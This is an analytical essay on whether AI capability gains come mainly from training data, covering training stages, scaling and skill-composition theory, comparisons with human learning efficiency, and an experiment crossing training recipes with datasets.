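# How much of AI progress comes from training data, and whether real-world data could bring human-level skills

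## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which a developer fits to a very large amount of text until it predicts well what comes next. People use these models to write software, analyse documents and carry out office tasks that take many steps. The models are much better at some kinds of work than at others, and many researchers explain both their progress and this unevenness by the training data. Training data is everything the developer fits the weights to, including web text, human demonstrations and the model's own graded attempts at tasks. In these researchers' view, models are strong at skills with plentiful data and weak at skills that leave few records. To address the weaknesses, some of them propose connecting models to real work through software tools, users, robots and instruments,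 and training on the data this produces.

### How developers train a current model

Training runs in stages, each using different data. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most text. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it pretrained its V4 models, released in April, on more than 32 trillion tokens from the public internet and licensed collections (DeepSeek, 2026).

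Most developers disclose less than that about any single stage. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images for Claude Opus 5, but no audio or video. The text includes web pages, licensed and private collections, printed works that the company acquired, machine-written text, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and data from employees' use of internal models. The form's highest range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a reader cannot tell whether the model was trained on 11 trillion or 100 trillion. Maynard, who collected developers' summaries, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI also report audio and video. Many developers have not published a summary, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement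 day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good answers. The examples for *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model that runs on a user's own device, covered reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and combined human work with synthetic data (training data written by a model or program). DeepSeek's research team produces its own question-and-answer pairs, a small part of which may come from user input. Anthropic pays workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to probe for bad behaviour, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

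Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader can be an ordinary program that compares the result with a known answer or runs a set of tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that having an unambiguous check for every prompt avoids the need to train a second model as the grader and the errors that model would make. Developers package such tasks as RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or problem sets with the grader built in.

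RL can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, and much of the argument about data depends on this. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each try and the developer samples 16 tries. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is about 81% at p = 0.1 but about 1.6% at p = 0.001. At the lower rate, all 16 tries fail in nearly every batch, and the model learns nothing because nothing distinguishes one failure from another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on RL, describes a case in which fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples was enough to get a model to pass on some attempts and fail on others, after which RL could start.

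Many developers now add a stage before post-training for much the same purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this stage, mid-training, as using 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected mathematics, science and code. The aim is to instill habits that RL can then amplify: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach, and splitting a goal into parts. As evidence, the paper cites a comparison in which the same RL recipe produced strong gains on Alibaba's Qwen models, whose mid-training contained a lot of worked reasoning, and failed entirely on Meta's Llama, which lacked it.

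Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different domains, using examples and RL, and then distilled them into a single model. In the Muse Glimmer pipeline, the student model writes an answer and the teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given at each token. A student can also learn from the teacher's text alone, so anyone who can query a model can collect its answers and train on them. This makes distillation the main way the benefits of one company's expensive data spread to others.

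### Four claims

The argument about data contains four claims that people seldom state apart:

1. Most gains in capability so far came from more and better training data.
2. Skill therefore follows the training distribution, meaning the range of situations the training data covers and how often each occurs, and rare skills lag behind common ones.
3. Most human work leaves no record that a developer could train on.
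4. Software tools, users and sensors could supply that record, and training on it would bring models to human level in the work it covers.

Forecasters usually divide past AI progress into gains from compute (the amount of calculation used in training) and a remainder they call algorithmic progress. In August 2025, Beren Millidge made the most direct case that a large part of this remainder really comes from data. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference almost entirely to a dataset that is larger and much closer to the skills developers measure. He offers this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tentatively supports his view, but warns that the underlying estimates could be off by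 close to a factor of ten.

Even in principle, it is hard to divide credit for AI progress among data, methods and compute. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* traces four breakthroughs to four new sources of data: a labelled image collection, the text of the web, human ratings of answers, and automatic checkers. But each breakthrough also needed a method that could use the data. Automatic checkers taught language models little until someone got reinforcement learning (RL) to work on them, and RL did not work until pretraining had made the models good enough to succeed sometimes. The amount of data is also hard to separate from compute, because training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Doubling the tokens for a model of a given size therefore doubles the compute. Only the effect of better data, at equal compute, can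 be cleanly separated from the effect of scale.

The claim about distribution holds only if the learner has weak transfer and low sample efficiency. Transfer is improvement on tasks the model wasn't trained on that comes from training on other tasks. If it were strong, gaps in the data would matter little. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If it were high, a handful of records would be enough to fill each gap.

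Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, builds on the weakness of sample efficiency in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He doubts that it has improved much in recent years, and thinks that developers have instead widened the distribution. In his account RL is a way of making data: spend compute against a checker to find the good attempts, then train the model to predict them. Since the model must already have some chance of succeeding, developers need expert demonstrations in every field, and he puts the need at hundreds of experts or more for each skill. Job listings at the data companies Mercor and Surge include specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, where RL has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. (Patel also sets the data needs of models beside those of people,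 and cites the short lag of open models behind closed ones as a sign that data, which distillation copies easily, drives progress.)

Patel does not expect this to cause commercial failure. Developers can bring common tasks into the training distribution and spread the cost over billions of sessions. But he expects part of many jobs to remain because nobody can train for it in advance. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

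In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra goes further and sees "no notable signs of generalization" at all. Von Werra explains uneven ability domain by domain. Models became good at code because public repositories hold finished programs along with every revision and the discussion around it. There are 28 million public repositories, with over a billion commits and 500 million merged changes a year. Models became good at mathematics once developers had gathered and synthesised up to a trillion tokens of it. They lag in science, where papers report the end product and leave out the failed experiments. The pattern fits this explanation but does not isolate the cause, because code is also unusually easy to check. Von Werra dismisses the idea that well-structured problems explain the success in coding, but offers no comparison that would separate the two explanations.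 A field with rich records and no good way to check results would be a better test.

Andrew Ng takes a milder position in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He grants that language models are far more general than earlier systems, which learned one game or one prediction task, and he counts their ability to generalise, though limited, among the reasons to expect rapid progress. But he complains that improvement has become piecemeal. To teach a model a niche in finance or how to use a web browser, researchers laboriously assemble data or build practice environments for that one thing, while a person generalises much further from much less.

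Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares the diagnosis. He told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. He concludes that the field needs a different way of learning. He therefore disagrees to some extent with people who want to collect more data, although his remark about generalisation is often cited to support them.

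The opposing view is that broad training produces general skills that carry over between fields. To predict text about everything, a model has to learn structure that many fields share, such as how arguments fit together, how procedures fail, or how to check a sum. The early history supports this. Von Werra himself recounts that GPT-2 could do many tasks from a prompt without further training, and that GPT-3 could learn somewhat novel ones from a handful of examples in its input, with no change to its weights (in-context learning). Sutskever likewise says that more pretraining improves a model at everything, more or less uniformly. If RL on mathematics also strengthens general habits such as checking and backtracking, then models that assist lawyers or engineers benefit too, and nobody needs a separate dataset for every part of the economy. On this view, rare skills lag for a while but then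 improve along with the others.

### Missing records and how to get them

Will Depue makes the fullest case for the other two claims in *A Stargate for Data*. He writes that the useful public text written by people comes to only about 300 trillion tokens, and that most of what organisations know never reached the web. He thinks models would already be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if developers had equally good data coverage of those fields. He therefore expects the speed of automation to depend directly on how fast someone collects the data.

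The missing knowledge Depue describes includes two kinds. Some of it is in private files, and getting it takes permission and effort. *The Great Data Integration Schlep* describes factories in which each machine stores its own data, one team cannot see the next team's, and lab notebooks and work orders are still on paper. Nobody ever wrote down the rest. Sean Cai, who follows the market for training data, said in a talk, AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), that a saved document records the state that work ended in, but an agent needs the sequence of decisions that led there. A licence can open the private files, but the unwritten knowledge has to be newly recorded, and some of a practitioner's reasons may not show up in any recording.

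In April 2026, Meta began installing software on the work computers of its US staff to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI*). It said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, and Meta let staff pause the recording for half an hour at a time or ask for an exemption. In June it paused the whole programme after the system had exposed sensitive data to the entire company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). So at least one large developer thought such records worth a dispute with its own employees. These reports don't cover whether the records improved a model.

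Connecting a model to real work can help in two ways. The model can read a firm's files while it works, which improves its performance today without changing its weights. A developer can also train the model on records of actions and their results. The claim about real-world data is that this second use, training, produces a skill the model did not have.

### Three things that people call "data"

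Much of the disagreement arises because the word "data" covers three activities. One is better selection of existing text. A developer removes duplicates and junk from a web crawl, or trains a classifier to keep the pages that raise test scores. The September 2026 experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* is almost exclusively about selection, since most of the collections it compares are subsets of Common Crawl. The write-up adds that selection draws on a finite stock of text and that the experiment did not test new sources, expert work or synthetic data. The experiment therefore cannot show that recording accountants at work would make a model better at accounting.

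Another is new material made by paid experts: demonstrations, scoring guides, and the tasks and graders inside RL environments. Patel and Millidge mostly mean this material when they write about the present. It contains knowledge that the web lacks, but experts have to invent the exercises, which may leave out what makes the real job hard.

The last is new records of real activity, which Depue and Meta are seeking. Cai considers these records more realistic than manufactured examples, which he thinks are useful mainly while a model is still learning the basics. He also alleges that suppliers routinely sell manufactured examples as real ones. If he is right, even the buyers may not know which kind produced a given gain.

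The model's own graded attempts are hard to place in this scheme because they depend on tasks and graders that people built, but also on an RL method and a great deal of compute. Patel can reasonably describe RL as data generation, but counting it that way makes the claim about past progress very hard to disprove. Almost any improvement in training then involves "data" at some point, so a fair test has to define in advance what counts as data.

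### Why past progress and real-world data come apart

Even if data did drive most past gains, filtering and paid experts may account for all of its contribution, and records of real work could still disappoint. Keystroke logs don't show why people did what they did. Often nobody grades the outcome, or the outcome arrives months later. Companies may refuse to share their records, as one reader of Depue's essay predicted. The inefficiency that Patel describes is also an obstacle, because if a model needs hundreds of experts' worth of examples to learn one skill, a rare job may never produce enough records.

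Suppose instead that compute and better training recipes produced most of the gains. Depue remarks that the leading developers trained on largely the same internet data. Shared data cannot explain much of the difference between their models, but a lack of some other data could still be holding all of them back. Real-world records might contain facts that no amount of web text does, such as what a technician tries when the manual is wrong. Better learning methods would make those records more valuable, since a model would need fewer of them. Sutskever imagines a similar future, in which a system starts out knowing little, like an eager fifteen-year-old, and learns each job by doing it.

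### Human-level skill, and what would count against each claim

A workable definition, which an experimenter can check, is that a model has human-level skill at a task if it matches a competent practitioner who gets the same information and the same time. The practitioner is someone who does the work for a living, not an average member of the public or the best in the world. Both must get the same information because errors can come from missing facts rather than lack of skill. Even a competent new employee would get a client's case wrong without having seen the client's file.

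The time allowed can decide the result of a comparison between people and AI. In November 2024 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gave the same AI research problems to 61 engineers and to AI agents. According to AfterQuery's *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training*, the best agent scored four times the average engineer when both had two hours, and people caught up as the limit rose towards 32 hours. AfterQuery sells expert data, and those agents are long out of date, but the effect of the time limit is a point about method. METR (2026) has since proposed giving people and AI equal budgets instead, and looking for the budget above which people become better value. Its trial case was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on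 agents, METR put that budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. Because equal time favours a fast system and equal money favours a cheap one, reports of results need to state the time limit or budget, as well as whether the comparison covers a task or a whole job. Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" concerns the whole job, so the model could still beat people on many separate tasks.

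Millidge proposed testing the claim about past progress by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. The claim fails if the 2025 recipe recovers most of the improvement when trained on 2022 data. Because "data" has the three senses above, a result for selected web text would settle the claim only for that sense.

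Good performance on an unfamiliar task is weak evidence against the claim that skill follows the training distribution when nobody outside the company knows what was in the training data. A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence. Skill would not be following the distribution as the claim requires if RL on one set of tasks raised scores about as much on distant tasks the developer had deliberately left out as on the trained tasks, or if rare skills improved in step with common ones as training grew.

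The claim about missing records would be weaker if an audit of ordinary workplaces found that existing emails, tickets and logs contain enough to reconstruct how people did the work. If a model matched practitioners in work whose steps nobody had recorded, the claim could still be true but would be unimportant.

The test for real-world data is to train two copies of a model at equal cost, one with records of real work and the other with the best selected text and expert-made examples. Both are then compared with practitioners at workplaces that supplied no records. If the copy trained with records does no better than the other at these workplaces, the claim that real-world data is a general route to human-level skill fails, though the data might still help at the firms that supplied it.

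## Theory: how much data a skill needs

How far rare skills lag depends on how many examples each skill needs and whether a model can build that skill from common ones instead. Nobody has measured this for professional skills, but theorists have modelled both factors.

### Why rare skills would come late

The simplest account comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that what a network knows consists of many separate pieces, which might be facts, rules of grammar or procedures such as addition. A network has either learned a given piece or it hasn't. Rank the pieces by how often they help to predict the next token, so that piece 1 is the most useful. The model assumes that the frequency of piece k falls as a power law:

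p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0

Suppose that a network learns a piece once its training set contains τ examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of piece k, so the network learns all the pieces for which D·p_k is at least τ. The rarest piece it learns has rank

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

The remaining avoidable error comes from the pieces beyond rank n. Adding up their frequencies gives an excess loss (prediction error above the achievable minimum) proportional to n^(−α), and therefore to D^(−α/(α+1)). Measured loss does fall roughly as a power of the amount of data. On this account, the smooth curve is an average over many small, sudden gains.

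Now take a skill that one example in 10^10 uses, and suppose the network needs 1,000 appearances. A random sample has to contain 10^13 examples, or ten trillion, before the skill turns up that often. If an example is a single token, current pretraining runs are large enough. A skill a hundred times rarer would need 10^15 tokens, which is over three times Depue's estimate of all the useful public text. But a developer who collects the records on purpose needs only 1,000 of them in either case. (A record of real work runs to thousands of tokens, but that matters little beside a factor of ten billion.)

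The rare pieces barely affect average loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models. With that value, ten times as much data lets a network learn about 8.4 times as many pieces but reduces its excess loss by only 16%.

The example makes three strong assumptions. It assumes that every piece needs the same number of appearances, however hard it is, that learning one piece doesn't help with another, and that each prediction uses only one piece. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, but the independence of the pieces matters more for the data argument. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. In that case, the 1,000 records would be enough only for a model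 that had already learned the prerequisites from a lot of other data.

### Whether networks learn this way

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data that they built to satisfy it. Each input specified one of 500 subtasks, and in each subtask the network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits held an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. They failed at each subtask below a rough threshold of data and succeeded above it, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly as the data increased. So the mechanism can produce a scaling law if the data has the right structure.

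The evidence that language has this structure is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways, treating each group as one skill. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The paper also found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, whereas the simple version of the theory predicts a single drop. This could be because most predictions use many skills, but that assumption makes the theory harder to refute.

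The number of times a skill must appear in training may also depend on how rare the skill is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two parity tasks, one of them ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, so the network needed about a fifth as many appearances of it as of the common one. This happened because of the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent takes small steps for a rare task because few examples contribute to them. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales its steps, so the rare task gets larger ones once the network has mastered the common task. I would not expect this to help much at a frequency of one in 10^10, because most training batches would contain no example of the skill.

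Frequency may also not be the only thing that sets the order of learning. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 simple tasks, including copying a word, turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and chains of such steps. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders), and mostly learned chains after their component steps. Two of the models had very different training data, one heavy in code and the other in ordinary text. If frequency alone set the order, their orders would probably have differed more, so difficulty and prerequisites probably matter too. But the most basic skills may be common in any mixture, and the agreement did not hold when the researchers measured each model against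 its own best score.

A smooth scaling law is weak evidence for the theory, because other mechanisms also produce one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments that found power-law scaling on data with no explicit power law in it, such as random walks on graphs. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to interference, which occurs because a model has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions. The data argument can still hold without the power law, though, because it requires only that rare skills get too few examples.

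### Skills that combine

Many professional tasks combine several skills, and a combination can be rare even when each skill is common. If three skills each occur independently in one example in 2,000, all three occur together in about one example in eight billion. A learner that needs to see the combination 1,000 times therefore needs about eight trillion examples. If it can instead learn the skills separately and combine them itself, it needs only about two million, enough to see each skill 1,000 times.

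*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives theoretical reasons to expect the second kind of learner. Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, and that a reader needs all of them to understand it. They measure understanding with multiple-choice questions, such as who feared violence in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". A model that can't answer will also tend to predict the surrounding text badly, which links skill to loss. They then derive from measured scaling laws that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

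Arora and Goyal's proof uses random graphs, but rough arithmetic shows why the delay between learning single skills and learning to combine them can be modest. If a model gets each skill right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four skills in a combination right about 81% of the time. To reach 95% on the combination, it has to cut its error on each skill to about a quarter. Arora and Goyal note that excess loss roughly halves when model size and data both grow tenfold. If errors on skills fall at the same rate, the combination lags by two such steps, or a hundredfold increase in both model size and data. That is a large increase, but it depends on how many skills a task combines, not on how many combinations exist. With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, so a model that can handle a substantial share of them must be handling many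 that it never saw in training.

This theory assumes that the model has probably seen every individual skill, and that new combinations come from the same random process as the old ones. It also infers efficient generalisation from the scaling laws rather than deriving it from how networks train. So it gives no reason to expect a model to acquire a skill that is missing from its data, such as a practitioner's unwritten way of spotting a bad invoice.

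Experiments suggest that models can combine skills but often need some practice at combining them. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model pretrained on two operations separately scored 0% on tasks that required one after the other. RL did not help, which fits the point that RL can only reinforce attempts that sometimes succeed. When the pretraining data included a modest share of combined examples, RL improved the combined skill. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a less extreme result in mathematics. RL on isolated skills often raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights above 69% on those skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them.

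Practising combinations of skills helps models with other combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared two kinds of RL practice, using the same starting model and budget. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations reached 42.6% after practice on combined problems, compared with 14.8% after practice on single skills. In another experiment, models practised only three-step problems and were tested on unseen problems of two to eight steps. Models trained with RL scored about 40 points higher on average than those trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. After RL on two-step problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% on three-step problems, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78% and 58%, respectively.

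How the parts fit together also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. RL improved performance on puzzles with more numbers and on expressions with unfamiliar structures, but some deep, lopsided structures stayed difficult. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had a 4-billion-weight model write programs that simulate bouncing objects. On unseen combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, its score rose from near zero to 60–70%. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. The paper's explanation is that parts of a program can simply be merged, whereas a hard mathematical problem may require a new step.

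These are small models working on puzzles and short programs, so their failures may not carry over to much larger models. Still, the results suggest that a developer needs data on each part of a job and enough examples of people combining the parts, but probably not records of every combination.

### The comparison with people

People seem to need far less data than either theory would suggest. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He puts the ratio at close to a million, which would require nearly 200 trillion tokens. The ratio is 50,000 for 10 trillion tokens, about 160,000 for the 32 trillion used to train DeepSeek's V4, and 500,000 for 100 trillion.

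Young children learn language from less data than language models do. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a polemic against the claim that language models are close to general intelligence, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear only 105 million words by the age of four. It estimates that the real number is likely at least ten to a hundred times lower.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, with repeated passes and carefully tuned settings. This comes close to testing what a model can learn from a human-sized supply of text. With 100 million tokens, their standard model of 1.4 billion weights scored 28% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and 27% on RACE, a reading test. Guessing gives 25% on both. Also training the model to predict text from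 partly masked input helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the data. The model was small and was trained on web pages rather than the speech a child hears, but its results were far below a teenager's.

The ratio of total data exaggerates the difference in one way, because a frontier model learns about far more subjects than any person does. As a rough estimate, the power law with Pythia's exponent implies that a network needs about 1,800 times as much data to learn 1,000 times as many pieces. If a frontier model knew 1,000 times as much as an adult, this would reduce the unexplained factor from 50,000–500,000 to roughly 30–300. Nobody knows how much more a model knows, but the gap for a given skill is probably much smaller than the gap in total data.

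Driving is a cleaner comparison because the person and the machine are learning the same skill. Patel puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours. By sixteen, the teenager has also spent about 93,000 waking hours in the physical world, nearly 5,000 times as long. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data than the teenager, even if all of those hours count.

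#### Evolution as pretraining

One objection is that evolution did most of a person's pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold it. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 megabytes. The figures differ mostly because each of the genome's roughly three billion letters takes a byte when stored as text but only two bits when packed. Either figure is tiny compared with the terabytes a frontier model's weights take up. Genes also don't vary with the language a child will speak, so they can't contain that language's vocabulary.

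This rules out a copy of trained weights, but not a very good learning rule, which could be short and still save a learner an enormous amount of data. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found the right settings and loss functions. But then the objection is that people have a better training recipe, which is close to his own view. He adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much more data than people to learn later skills. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas models still need large amounts of expert data after pretraining.

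#### Sensory data

The count of words leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a ten-trillion-token training set is only 100 times larger. Counting raw bits instead would shrink the gap further or even reverse it, depending on how much of the signal from the eyes one counts as redundant.

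He replies that blind or deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they receive much less sensory data. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that the amount people see or hear isn't what makes them efficient learners. It is weaker evidence about physical experience in general, since blind and deaf people still handle objects, move around and see or feel the results of what they do.

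#### In-context learning

Comparing a person's lifetime with a model's pretraining may also be wrong. An adult who learns a new tool in an afternoon relies on everything they learned before, so the fairer comparison is with a pretrained model that has the tool's manual in its input. Models often do well in this comparison. For example, they can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, with no further training.

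This shows that sample efficiency depends heavily on what the learner already knows. But unlike a person, a model loses the skill when the manual leaves its input, unless someone saves notes or trains the model on the material. If a few examples in the input were enough for most professional skills, developers would also have little reason to pay hundreds of experts for each skill. But some of that money may go toward making models more reliable at skills they already partly have, so the spending doesn't show how many examples a model needs to gain a basic grasp of a skill.

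### How much data a larger model would save

The last objection is that larger models need less data, and that the brain is very large. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. The Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, gives a way to estimate the effect:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data.

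Start with a model that makes the best use of its compute. Compute is proportional to N·D, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. This lowers the size term by about a% and raises the data term by about b%. At the best split the two changes cancel:

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data D′, where

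B/D′^b = (1 + b/a)·B/D^b

and the saving is

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

E, A and B have dropped out. With the published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 according to Arora and Goyal, the saving is about 8.5 times. Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the formula in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a saving of about 7 times. Patel's figure of roughly ten is therefore about right. A model with 20 times as many weights, to match his figure for the brain, would save about 4.5 times with the published exponents.

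The saving is larger for models deliberately kept small. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the published constants give a saving of about 55 times. That is still far below 50,000, so by this formula size alone cannot make up the difference in total data. Size could make up much more of the difference in data per skill if breadth explains as much of the ratio as the calculation above allows.

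The formula is less reliable when data is scarce, which is the case that matters for a comparison with people. Its separate terms imply that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu and colleagues found that the benefit grows with model size. When they used the smaller datasets to predict results on the largest, the Chinchilla form had a typical error of 0.031, against 0.006 for a formula in which size and data interact. That formula extends one derived from the theory of separate skills:

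L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

Repeating the derivation with this simpler version gives a saving of (1 + 1/(1+α))^(1+α), or about 2 for small α. So changing the formula doesn't clearly make the objection valid, although Xu and colleagues tested no model above 1.4 billion weights.

Neither formula gives the amount of data a particular skill needs. Both describe the average loss over all the text in a test set, which a rare skill hardly affects. If a skill matters for one token in 10^10, and learning it reduces the error on that token by ten bits, the average loss falls by a billionth of a bit. Two models could therefore have the same measured loss while only one had the skill. Arora and Goyal point out that models with equal loss can differ somewhat on language tasks, and the difference could be much larger for tasks this rare.

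The formulas also treat D as the amount of text from a fixed mixture. A thousand records of a rare job would change the mixture but add almost nothing to D, so the formulas would predict almost no benefit. Under the model of separate skills, the same records could be enough to learn the job.

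## Experiments that change the data and the training recipe separately

When a company releases a new model, it has usually changed the data, the recipe and the compute together, so we can't tell from the model's scores which change helped. Millidge's proposed test avoids this problem by pairing both old and new recipes with both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, using one published recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025.

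### Crossing recipes with data

Patel and Han trained models on combinations of training recipes and data collections from different years, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an openly documented language model. Between the two, researchers changed the optimiser, the starting values of the weights, the way a model encodes word order, and much else. The earliest data collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, whose builders selected text from crawls of the whole web, using a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

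The researchers couldn't compare the models by loss because each model had learned from different text. A model trained on tidy explanatory prose predicts similar prose well and forum posts badly, so the choice of test text would determine which model scored best. They instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

Compute efficiency gains can be measured by plotting score against training compute, with a separate curve for each combination of data and training recipe. The horizontal distance between two curves gives the gain. If the old data needs 10^19 FLOP to reach a score that the new data reaches with 10^18, the gain is tenfold. In general, the gain is a function f(C), where the new version with compute C/f(C) matches the old version with compute C. If the curves are parallel on a logarithmic scale, f(C) is constant. Otherwise, it varies with C.

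At 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found that six years of improvements in data gave a 12.0-fold gain, while six years of improvements in training recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. They summarise the gain from data as 3.24 times as large. Because the gains multiply, comparing their logarithms is a fairer way to divide the credit, and by that measure data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

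### The joint gain is smaller than it should be

If the two gains were independent, making both changes at once would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). But Patel and Han report that moving data and recipe forward together gives a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the gains are mostly independent. The evidence for independence is that a linear model, which adds an effect for the data to an effect for the recipe, explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. That is a weak test. Suppose that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and consider only the four corners of the grid. In powers of ten of compute, the gains are 0 for the old data and recipe, 1.08 for new data alone, 0.57 for a new recipe alone and 1.18 for both. Adding separate effects explains about 94% of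 the variance among these four numbers, even though the joint gain, as a multiple of compute, is only a third of what independence implies. So a figure of 88% can't rule out an interaction of this size.

The kind of interaction depends on what Patel and Han held fixed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Patel described in advance a plan to vary the data under the newest recipe and the recipe on the newest data. If they kept to it, the joint figure implies that better data gave a gain of only about 4 times with GPT-2's recipe, against 12 times with OLMo-2's, and that the newer recipe gave a gain of only about 1.25 times on OpenWebText. Newer recipes would then be much better at using good data. If they instead measured each gain from the 2019 starting point, the same numbers would mean that the gains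 from better data and better recipes partly overlap.

Under either reading, data accounts for between half and nine tenths of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale. Using the 2025 recipe on 2019 data achieves less than half of that gain. By Millidge's criterion, the data claim therefore holds for selected web text at this scale, but the ratio of 3.24 looks much more precise than it is.

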